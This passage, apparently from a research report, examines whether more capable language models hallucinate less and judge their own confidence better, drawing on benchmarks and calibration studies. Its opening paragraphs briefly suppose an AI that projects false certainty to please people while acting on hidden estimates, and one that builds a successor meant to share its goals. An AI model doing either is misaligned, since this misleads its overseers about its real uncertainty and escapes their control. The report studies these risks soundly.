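Training can make overconfidence worse. If developers reward every step of a run that ends in success, they also reward any unjustified certainty along the way. Companies may have a commercial reason not to correct this overconfidence. One participant in the discussion imagined an AI that concludes it can't safely help build a more capable successor. If the company didn't want to slow down, it might retrain the AI until the AI agreed to continue.

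However, an AI can sound confident without holding a false belief. It might learn to sound certain because people like certainty, while still acting on better estimates. People would then know less than the AI about how uncertain it was, and if its goals were bad, this would be more dangerous than an honest mistake.

An AI may also do irreversible damage before it can correct its beliefs. Suppose it puts the risk of each action at 1 in 1,000 when the risk is really 1 in 100. Its first failure will come, on average, at the 100th action, and if that failure is a catastrophe, correcting the estimate afterwards won't undo the harm. Misaligned AI faces the same problem. An AI that built a more capable successor in the false belief that the successor would share its goals could cause a disaster for itself as well as for people.

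One commenter asked why we should expect AI systems to get better at avoiding severe side effects faster than they gain the power to cause them, and the fourth view needs an answer. Omohundro and Bostrom show why a capable AI would try to form accurate beliefs, but not how soon it would succeed.

### Evidence that would help to decide

The view would gain support if more capable models became less overconfident without special training, including on long and unfamiliar projects where they rarely learn the outcome. It would also gain support if agents that failed a few times became more cautious about related tasks. Barkan and colleagues found that some models became more cautious after failing and others barely changed. A serious accident caused by a highly capable AI, in which investigators found a false belief and no harmful goal, would count strongly against the view.

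The claim about early warnings is harder to test by watching AI systems in use, because a fall in failed attempts could mean either better goals or better judgement. Barkan and colleagues suggest measuring models' confidence in simulated tests of human oversight, where researchers know what the model is trying to do. If better-calibrated models made fewer attempts in those tests and succeeded in a larger share of them, that would support the claim. If they made just as many failed attempts, overconfidence would not be producing the warnings.

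## Do more capable models know more and invent less?

More capable language models know many more facts than earlier ones. Whether they also invent less depends on how often they guess when they don't know, which varies widely among leading models. On one test in the autumn of 2026, one leading model guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and another guessed on 4%. Defenders of the fourth view expect capability to remove false beliefs, so it matters which improvements came with capability and which came from developers' decisions.

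### Where invented facts come from

The main theory comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Their argument starts with base models, which developers have trained only to predict text. Imagine a quiz in which half of the statements are true sentences from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A base model can take this quiz without further training, by marking as true every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, approximately:

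Share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of quiz statements misjudged

Producing true statements is therefore at least as hard as recognising them. The factor of two appears because half of the quiz's statements are true and half are false.

The exact version subtracts two corrections. One is the number of acceptable replies to a question divided by the number of false ones. A question about a birthday has two acceptable replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so this correction is about half a percentage point. If a model misjudges 10% of the quiz, at least 19% of the birthday statements it generates will be false, provided the other correction is negligible.

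The other correction measures a form of miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text. Training on text prediction pushes this correction towards zero. A base model whose training text didn't include someone's birthday might reasonably give every date the same probability, 1 in 365. But it will write a date about as often as people do, and the date will nearly always be wrong. To avoid such errors, the model would have to depart from its training text, for instance by writing "I don't know" far more often than people do.

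Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know", so the theory doesn't make hallucination inevitable in the assistants people use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of answers combined with a calculator would never hallucinate if together they said "I don't know" to any question they couldn't answer.

### Facts that appear only once

Some errors disappear as models improve, because the facts follow a pattern that a better model can learn or work out. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

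Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that was missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues use the share of facts that appear exactly once in that text to estimate how often a base model will lack such a fact. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, they expect the model to invent at least 20% of the birthdays it gives.

The reasoning comes from a method Alan Turing devised to estimate how much a sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the net. The next butterfly then has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a species the naturalist hasn't caught yet. Likewise, if many people's birthdays appear only once in the training text, many other people's birthdays probably don't appear at all.

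The theorem also allows for chance, which matters a good deal in smaller collections of text. With 100 million training examples, a 20% share of facts seen once guarantees an error rate of about 18%. With one million examples, it guarantees only about 8%. (Both figures assume a perfectly calibrated base model.)

The bound does not include model size. A larger model may retain more of its training text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that was never in that text. To avoid guessing, it needs more data or a search tool, or it must answer "I don't know". Real training text also contains mistakes. The theorem leaves these out, and Kalai and colleagues expect them to raise error rates.

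### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could teach models to abstain when unsure, but most tests of AI models discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

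They propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. This reverses the rule for abstaining from the start of this report, since the examiner chooses the threshold and derives the penalty from it. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, while "I don't know" still scores zero.

| Confidence in the answer | Expected score if t = 0.5 | Expected score if t = 0.9 |
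|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −5.0 |
| 70% | 0.4 | −2.0 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.5 |

A model that is 70% sure of an answer should therefore give it when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. If the test didn't state the threshold, even a perfectly calibrated model would have no basis for choosing. Examiners could also test a model's calibration without asking it for a percentage, by checking whether it answers fewer questions, and gets a larger share of them right, as the threshold rises.

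The mathematics of the rule is simple and correct. It is less certain that scoring explains why hallucinations have persisted, because Kalai and colleagues infer this from the incentives and didn't compare models trained under different scoring rules. Announcing a penalty may also achieve little by itself, since the models in Wang and colleagues' study almost never abstained when warned about penalties. Developers would probably have to use such penalties in training as well as in tests.

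### How often leading models guess

The figures at the start of this section come from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. Its benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. The firm defines the hallucination rate as:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

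The rate excludes correct answers, so it measures what a model does when it fails to give one. In its November 2026 article on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, the firm reported a rate of 59%. In late October it measured 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis gives 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

A model that knows little can still have a low rate if it declines the questions it can't answer. On an earlier version of the firm's results page, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined nearly all such questions. A model can also have a high rate while making few false statements. If it gets 95 questions out of 100 right and guesses wrongly on the other five, its rate is 100%.

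The numbers of right and wrong answers give a fuller picture. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones (the scoring rule above with t = 0.5). The net score and either the accuracy or the hallucination rate are enough to calculate both percentages. The table below shows results from the start of November, rounded to whole numbers.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
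|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers of any model on the benchmark, but it made more than four times as many false statements as Gemini 4 Carbon. About 24% of Fable 5.1's full answers were wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's. Fable 5.1 may still be more useful to someone who can easily check the answers, since it gave nine more correct ones than Carbon.

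The ranking depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer lost nine points, the same answers would give Carbon a score of about 18, Opus 5.5 about −91 and Fable 5.1 −130. The models didn't take the test under that rule and might have abstained more often if they had. However, an operator who put one of them in charge of something dangerous would care much more about this kind of score than about accuracy.

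### A year of progress

Accuracy on this benchmark has risen quickly. When the firm launched it in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of 40 models, with 53%, and only four models had a net score above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The highest accuracy was 57% in April 2026 and 68% by November. The last figure understates the improvement, because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy. The best net score rose from 13 to 54 over the year.

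Hallucination rates have moved less steadily. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, while accuracy rose by four points. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%. Artificial Analysis had changed its questions in the meantime, so the increase may not be real, but there is no sign that the improvement continued.

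OpenAI's own figures for hallucination are far lower. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company gave 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, and briefly 2%, while its figure for the previous model changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. Both sets of results show a large improvement between the two models. But a reader who saw only one set would think either that GPT-6 Astra rarely invents anything or that, when it lacks the answer, it invents one half the time. Neither set shows how often the model will be wrong in a particular job, which depends on how much of that job requires knowledge it lacks.

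### Long answers with sources

Short factual questions are a small part of what people ask of AI. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested longer answers on subjects where mistakes can be serious. It used 250 starting questions each on legal cases, medical guidelines and academic research, plus 200 on programming. Another AI model read each conversation and asked two follow-up questions. The researchers told the tested models to cite a source for each factual claim.

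To check the answers on law, medicine and research, an AI judge picked out individual claims, searched for the cited sources and read them in full where it could. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the source was wrong or didn't support it. For programming, it counted a whole answer as hallucinated if the code used a package or function that doesn't exist. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The two human reviewers agreed with each other on 92.5%, so the judge was a little less reliable than a person.

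| Model | Average hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30% |

The larger and stronger models in each family did better. Comparing the nano, mini and standard versions of GPT-5 gives the clearest evidence on the effect of size, though OpenAI may also have trained the three differently. The rate fell by 13 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, about as much as it fell from the smallest GPT-5 model to the largest.

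These rates are far higher than a typical user would see, because Fan and colleagues deliberately chose obscure material. Half of their research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. They note that the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of around 1% on an older test of long answers about well-documented topics, even without web access. The models are also from 2025, and their developers have since released several stronger ones. The study's clearest finding is that a model can be almost perfect on familiar subjects and wrong most of the time on unfamiliar ones.

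Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, because the model rereads the whole conversation each time. But in programming, models did better in later rounds. Fan and colleagues think this is because the requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

On the research questions, Fan and colleagues separated wrong references from real references that didn't support the claim.

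| Model | Wrong reference | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28% | 74% |
| The same, with web search | 6% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 84% |
| The same, with web search | 7% | 30% |

In one example, a model cited a real paper about a set of test questions and described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", but according to the paper, the answers should not change over time. The title and authors were correct, so a reader would have had to open the paper to find the mistake.

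Web search nearly eliminated wrong references but left many unsupported claims. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because paper titles appear all over the internet, whereas the details appear only in the full text. Many papers were available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. The gap may therefore narrow as developers give models better reading tools.

This kind of error is a particular problem for defenders of the second view, who worry about safety research that looks sound but is wrong. A reviewer who checked only whether GPT-5.2's references were correct would have caught at most one in eight of the faulty claims it made with web search. Search had removed most of the errors that are easy to notice and fewer of the others. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on reviewers' verdicts to have a similar effect.

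### What longer reasoning adds

Turning on reasoning usually lowers a model's hallucination rate, but adding more reasoning doesn't reliably lower it further. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46% without reasoning, 29% with a little, 34% with a medium amount and 26% with a lot. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 45% and 46% at every level Fan and colleagues tried. DeepSeek's reasoning model did slightly worse than its ordinary one across the whole benchmark, at 77% against 76%.

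Longer reasoning also tends to produce longer answers with more claims in them. At its lowest reasoning level, Claude Opus 4.5 produced 1,184 legal claims for the judge to check, and about 550 were hallucinated. At its highest level, it produced 1,454, and about 650 were hallucinated. The number of hallucinated claims rose by roughly a hundred, even though the rate fell slightly.

*HalluWorld* (2026), which compares models' statements with artificial worlds whose contents the researchers know completely, also found small effects. On its hardest tasks, reasoning lowered the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 19.5% to 17.8% and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 20.0% to 17.9%. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, had the lowest rate, at 15.5%. GPT-5.5, which is much more capable overall, had a rate of 17.1%. The differences are small enough that the order may mean little, but the results show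 no sign of a large advantage from general capability.

Reasoning can help a model either find the right answer or abstain when it has none. Fan and colleagues tested abstention with 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and papers and others about invented ones. Models abstained less often on the real items, perhaps because a few traces of them appeared in the training data and gave the models some chance of being right. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more, especially on the real items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. The effect of reasoning on guessing therefore seems to depend on how a developer has trained the model to reason.

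### What search adds

Search supplies facts that a model never learned, which is the one kind of error that Kalai and colleagues' theory says a bigger model can't fix. It can also update knowledge that has gone out of date since training (a later section covers an incident in which outdated knowledge played a part). Google's FACTS benchmark has one set of questions that models answer from memory and another for which they can search. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, the scores were:

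| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% | 73% |

The two columns use different sets of questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure only the effect of search. But the gap between the best and worst models is 46 points from memory and 11 with search, which suggests that a good search tool can make up for much of what a model doesn't remember.

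The gains on HalluHard were uneven. Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from 86% to 29% on medical guidelines and from 84% to 30% on research questions, but its rate on programming rose from 26% to 29%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning improved in programming but got slightly worse on legal cases. Kalai and colleagues add that if a search finds nothing useful and the test gives no credit for "I don't know", guessing is still the model's best policy.

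### What developers can choose

A comparison of two Google models comes close to isolating the effect of abstention. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% at its launch. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a rate 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Yet their accuracy was nearly the same in Artificial Analysis's results from March 2026, at 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On these figures, the newer model gave about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only one fewer right answer.

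It can't have achieved this by knowing more, since its accuracy didn't rise. Nor can it have simply refused more questions at random, because avoiding that many wrong answers would then have lost it about 23 right ones. The newer model must have been fairly good at telling which of its answers were doubtful. The older one may have had the same ability and guessed anyway, in which case Google mainly changed what the model did with its doubts. (The next section asks how well models' stated confidence matches their success.)

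Accuracy, by contrast, seems to rise with capability. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its benchmark, it found that larger models tended to be more accurate. In HalluHard, results improved from the smallest models to the largest, and the best scores have risen throughout the past year. No developer had to give up anything else to gain accuracy, because a model that knows more is better at almost every task.

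A cautious model will sometimes withhold a right answer, and most tests count that against it. This has begun to change. Artificial Analysis now gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5% in its main ranking of models. If only accuracy counted, a model could expect to gain from any answer with a chance above zero of being right. Under the current weights, a model that gets 60% of the questions right and guesses wrongly on half of the rest could expect one more answer to raise its score only if that answer had at least a 77% chance of being right.

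Only part of the fourth view's prediction therefore holds. As models become more capable, they have fewer false beliefs and gaps in their knowledge about well-documented subjects, largely without anyone aiming for this. But the rate at which they present guesses as facts has both risen and fallen, and in November 2026 the most knowledgeable models were among those that did it most often. A company deciding whether to give a model authority over a power grid or a laboratory can't infer this rate from how much the model knows, and would have to measure it on the unfamiliar questions likely to come up in the job.

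## Do more capable models know how likely they are to be right?

More capable models often look better calibrated, but much of the improvement comes from being right more often. In several studies, they were no better than weaker models at telling which of their answers were wrong. This counts against the fourth view, that models become better at judging when they might be wrong as they become more capable.

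### Two early findings

The first large study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), reported that Anthropic's larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. In one test, the researchers gave a model a question with a proposed answer, such as "George Washington" for the first US president, and asked whether the answer was true. The probability the model gave to "True" served as its confidence. A model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) was quite well calibrated on this test, in which half of the proposed answers were correct.

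Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that rewards the answers people prefer, were much worse calibrated because their probabilities were too extreme. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes probabilities less extreme, to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. On a true-or-false question, this turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%. The adjustment doesn't change which answers have higher confidence, so the models' original probabilities still contained useful information about which answers were doubtful.

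A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the same pattern in a much stronger model. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training made its calibration worse.

Calibration also improved sharply from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested both models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

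Together, these results suggested that larger models are better at judging whether their own answers are right, and that post-training weakens this ability. Later studies have found exceptions to both claims.

### Agreement between repeated answers

All the early tests offered a fixed list of answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured confidence by how many agreed in meaning. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions.

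Nearly all the base models, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. A model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error. A small model that gets few questions right gives scattered answers, and the scatter correctly indicates its low accuracy.

The researchers' explanation is that ordinary text prediction already penalises miscalibration. If a base model puts 70% on its top answer to a certain kind of question, and that answer is right 60% of the time, its average penalty under the usual training score (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next) is about 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would cut the penalty to 0.673. This is an easy improvement, so training should normally produce it. The model can make the correction without having the right answer, as long as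 it can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give.

If this is correct, calibration should fail when a model can't predict its own answer, and it did with step-by-step reasoning on maths problems. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned before answering. Their most common answer to a school maths problem was almost always right, but it was often only modestly more common than the others. If 30 of 50 attempts give the same answer, the measured confidence is 60%, even when that answer is nearly certain to be right.

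Post-training can also break the mechanism, because it often uses a different score. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one, was significantly miscalibrated. Because all three are versions of the same model, this is better evidence about the cause than a comparison between different companies' models.

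Post-training does not always make a model's confidence less reliable. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3, a family of open models. The post-trained versions had lower calibration error and higher AUROC at every size and with all three confidence measures the study tried. Post-training covers many methods with different rewards, and its effect seems to depend on which methods a developer uses and how researchers measure the model's confidence.

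The theory behind the good result for base models covers only questions that resemble the training text, a limit that matters for safety. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the theory to fail on tests built from common misconceptions, where a model may repeat the same popular error in all 50 answers.

### Long stretches of text

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied a kind of calibration that doesn't involve right or wrong answers. They compared how uncertain a model is about each next word when writing its own text with how badly it predicts the next word of human text. In a calibrated model the two are equal. A model's writing becomes incoherent if it is too uncertain and repetitive if it is too certain.

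Base models start out close to calibrated and drift as they write. One odd word gives the model an unfamiliar text to continue, which makes another odd word more likely. The researchers measured this drift in four model families, using Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to programming problems, and asked how fast it shrinks as models grow. They fitted the formula:

Calibration error = constant × sizeᵉ

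The exponent e measures how quickly the error changes with model size. If e is −0.10, a tenfold increase in size multiplies the error by 10⁻⁰·¹⁰, or about 0.79, which cuts it by about a fifth. Cutting the error to a tenth takes ten such increases, which make the model ten billion times larger.

| Exponent | Source of the figure | Error left after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve the error | Increase needed to cut it to a tenth |
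|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | Theory, for short stories | 79% | 1,000 times | 10 billion times |
| −0.13 | Newer models, ordinary text | 74% | 200 times | 50 million times |
| −0.35 | Newer models, code | 45% | 7 times | 700 times |

The first row refers to the amount of training data, and the other two refer to the number of parameters. Cao and colleagues assume that the two quantities grow together. In older model families, the exponent for ordinary text was about zero, so bigger models drifted about as much as small ones.

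The theory uses the same idea as the birthday example in the previous section. A model is likely to go wrong after a word it saw only once in training, so the result depends on how often such words come up. If the frequency of the nth most common word is proportional to 1/nᵅ, the exponent is 1/α − 1. For the short stories, α is about 1.11, which gives an exponent of −0.10. Code has fewer rare words, so its α is higher, at 1.5, which gives −0.33. However much text a developer collects, it will contain new rare words that appear only once.

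Today's assistants nevertheless write long, coherent texts, because post-training makes them more certain about each word. It also makes their writing less varied and makes them worse at predicting human text. In the largest models Cao and colleagues tested, post-training raised this certainty too far.

This result is weak evidence about whether a model's claims are true, because a model could be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still write fluent nonsense. It is more relevant to agents that work for a long time on their own output. Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors become less consistent over longer runs may have a similar cause, though neither study tested this.

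### Confidence that stays where it is

Most users see only the confidence that a model states in words or numbers. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven small post-trained models for an answer and a confidence score on two multiple-choice tests. One covered school science. The other, TruthfulQA, is built from common misconceptions. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests, whatever its size. These are the science results for one family:

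| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 34% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 billion | 67% | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 3 billion | 75% | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion | 88% | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 14 billion | 92% | 0.02 | 0.66 |

The largest model has very low calibration error, but this measure can improve without a model getting better at recognising its mistakes. A student who said "I'm 90% sure" about every answer would become better calibrated by studying, simply because their accuracy would rise towards 90%. Discrimination improved only a little with size, and another model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, got 89% of the science questions right with an AUROC of 0.51, which is practically chance.

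This calibration got worse on harder questions. On TruthfulQA, the largest Qwen2.5 model's accuracy fell to 79% and its calibration error rose to 0.13. An operator who had tested the model only on the science questions would have trusted it too much.

A model's level of confidence is easy to correct afterwards with suitable test questions. Shen used 200 of them to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a more realistic figure, which brought the calibration error as low as 0.02. But Shen also proves that such a correction can't improve discrimination, because it keeps the answers in the same order. Shen then looked for a confidence level above which a model would, with 95% certainty, be wrong at most 20% of the time. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had one, and two of those involved models that got about 90% of the questions right anyway. No combination had such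 a level when the limit was 10%.

### When accuracy is held equal

Comparing models on questions where they do equally well tests whether rising accuracy explains most of the improvement. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, did this with three models of 8, 12 and 14 billion parameters. They kept only the hard science questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong, so each model was 54% accurate. The Brier score worsened steadily with model size.

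This is weak evidence about size, because the three models come from different companies and differ in other ways too. The researchers also point out that their filter probably kept the easiest and hardest questions and removed those in between. And they used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right, instead of measuring stated confidence.

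The study's evidence about the probes is more convincing. Hager and colleagues trained them on easy questions, which the models got right more than 90% of the time, and then tested them on GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter model got 25% of these questions right, and a probe applied to the model's activity before it answered had a calibration error of 0.73, because the training data contained too few failures for the probe to learn to detect them. Disrupting the model during probe training, so that the model failed more often, cut the error to 0.28 but barely improved discrimination. As models get better, developers will have fewer failures to train such probes on.

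### Larger models on the same questions

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared much stronger models by asking each for a confidence figure with every answer to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
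| Grok-4 | 49% | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 31% | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| GLM-4.6 | 21% | 0.38 | 0.74 |

The two most accurate models were the worst at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. GPT-5 did well on both measures, so the two abilities are compatible, but neither can be inferred from the other. Reasoning helped Sonnet 4.5, whose calibration error was 0.32 without it. Five models from five companies are too few to show a trend, and their developers have since released stronger ones. But the table shows that in 2025 the differences between companies were larger than accuracy would predict.

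### Predicting success before starting

An agent usually has to decide whether to attempt a task before it has an answer to assess. In three experiments, Barkan and colleagues tested how well Llama, GPT and Claude models predict their success before they start.

In the first, they showed each model 1,140 short programming tasks and asked how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. The instructions warned that failing a task after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The models then tried the tasks in separate runs. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't.

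Claude models became steadily less overconfident as they got newer and stronger, and their discrimination seemed to improve too. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either. The Claude models had started from a low level, and most still had worse discrimination than several Llama and GPT models.

### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, a model received nine of the contracts described earlier and won or lost a dollar on each one it accepted. Before each decision, it estimated its chance of success, and its instructions were to learn from its earlier results.

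To make the odds even, the researchers used 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and built every possible sequence of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks, giving 512 (2⁹) trials. They adjusted the tasks slightly for the two newest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

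The models differed greatly in how much they learned. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts over time, reached the ideal acceptance rate of about half by the fifth contract, and earned more. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved a lot. Stronger models tended to learn more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even after failing half of the tasks, every model still predicted that it would succeed on more than half.

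The profits came mainly from declining more contracts, and only slightly from better discrimination between solvable and unsolvable ones. Suppose that 50 of 100 contracts are solvable, and that a model gains $1 for each solvable contract it accepts and loses $1 for each unsolvable one. If it accepts 95, including 49 solvable ones, it earns $3. If it keeps the same ranking but accepts only the 50 it considers most promising, 31 of which are solvable, it earns $12.

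Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions were consistent with their confidence estimates. For each level of past profit, they looked for a confidence threshold above which a model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. The models were also risk-averse, accepting a bet with equal possible gain and loss only when they estimated their chance of winning at above 50%. The thresholds explain how a small drop in confidence could have a large effect. If a model accepts only contracts above 80%, and most of its estimates lie between 80% and 85%, lowering each estimate by five points makes it decline nearly all the contracts.

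This suggests that better estimates would lead to better decisions, so improving agents' calibration could make them safer. However, the models had to write the estimate and the decision on the same line, so the estimate may have influenced the decision simply because it came first. In Wang and colleagues' study, models did not act on their stated confidence when the prompt set large penalties.

### Confidence during a long task

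The third experiment most closely resembles the real work of agents. The models tried to fix 499 reported faults in real software, and could run up to 70 commands on each. After every command, they estimated their chance of eventually succeeding. Barkan and colleagues tested five set-ups of OpenAI models and five of Claude models, some with reasoning turned on. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each fault.

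Most models' estimates of how likely they were to be right did not improve as they worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Discrimination was significantly better at the end than after the first command in only four of the ten set-ups.

The Sonnet models' confidence first rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve, which made their estimates more informative. It then rose gradually on the tasks they would fail, until the two groups were harder to tell apart than at the start. A supervisor deciding which jobs to check would have learned more by asking for estimates early on than just before the end. However, several Sonnet models gave noticeably better estimates when the researchers asked them to review the work they had submitted.

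The models that reasoned at length did no better than the others, and some did worse. This surprised the researchers, who had expected reasoning training to encourage models to notice and correct their mistakes.

The design has several limits. Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off in the first two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before giving its "advance" estimate. People rarely use strong models without reasoning. The researchers also left out of the contracts every task that only some models could solve, and those may be the hardest to predict. They did not compare the models with human programmers, although an earlier study they cite, which used trivia and drawings, found models about as good as people, or better, at this kind of discrimination. The newest models they tested were from late 2025. The rise in confidence during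 long tasks is the result that most needs repeating on current agents, which work for much longer than 70 commands.

A model's judgement of what it can do may also depend on details that shouldn't matter. Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, had four models invent science and engineering tasks that they were confident they could do. The researchers then replaced technical terms, translated the instructions and changed the numbers by about 15%. The models labelled between 46% and 79% of the altered tasks impossible. Some alterations may really have made the task impossible, since the researchers checked only a tenth of them by hand. The test also measures consistency rather than calibration, but a model whose judgement changes this easily can't be well calibrated on both versions of a task.

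### Training a model to state its chances

If calibration doesn't reliably come with capability, developers can train for it directly. Wu and colleagues did this by training a small model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, on about 17,000 maths problems. Ordinary training on such problems, like the tests described in the previous section, doesn't reward a model for expressing doubt.

Preliminary experiments used the confidence thresholds and matching penalties that Kalai and colleagues had proposed for tests, but this approach failed. The model learned to refuse more often, but the threshold barely affected its behavior, and it refused even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

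In the method that worked, the model states a confidence, p, with its answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between p and that 1 or 0.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |

As with weather forecasts, a model gets the highest average score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is q and the model states p, its average reward is q² − (p − q)². A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 if it says so and 0.27 if it claims 90%. A model that already states its true chance can increase its average reward only by raising q, which means getting better at maths.

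Wu and colleagues tested the result on 100 very hard maths problems and then, without further training, on the factual questions of SimpleQA.

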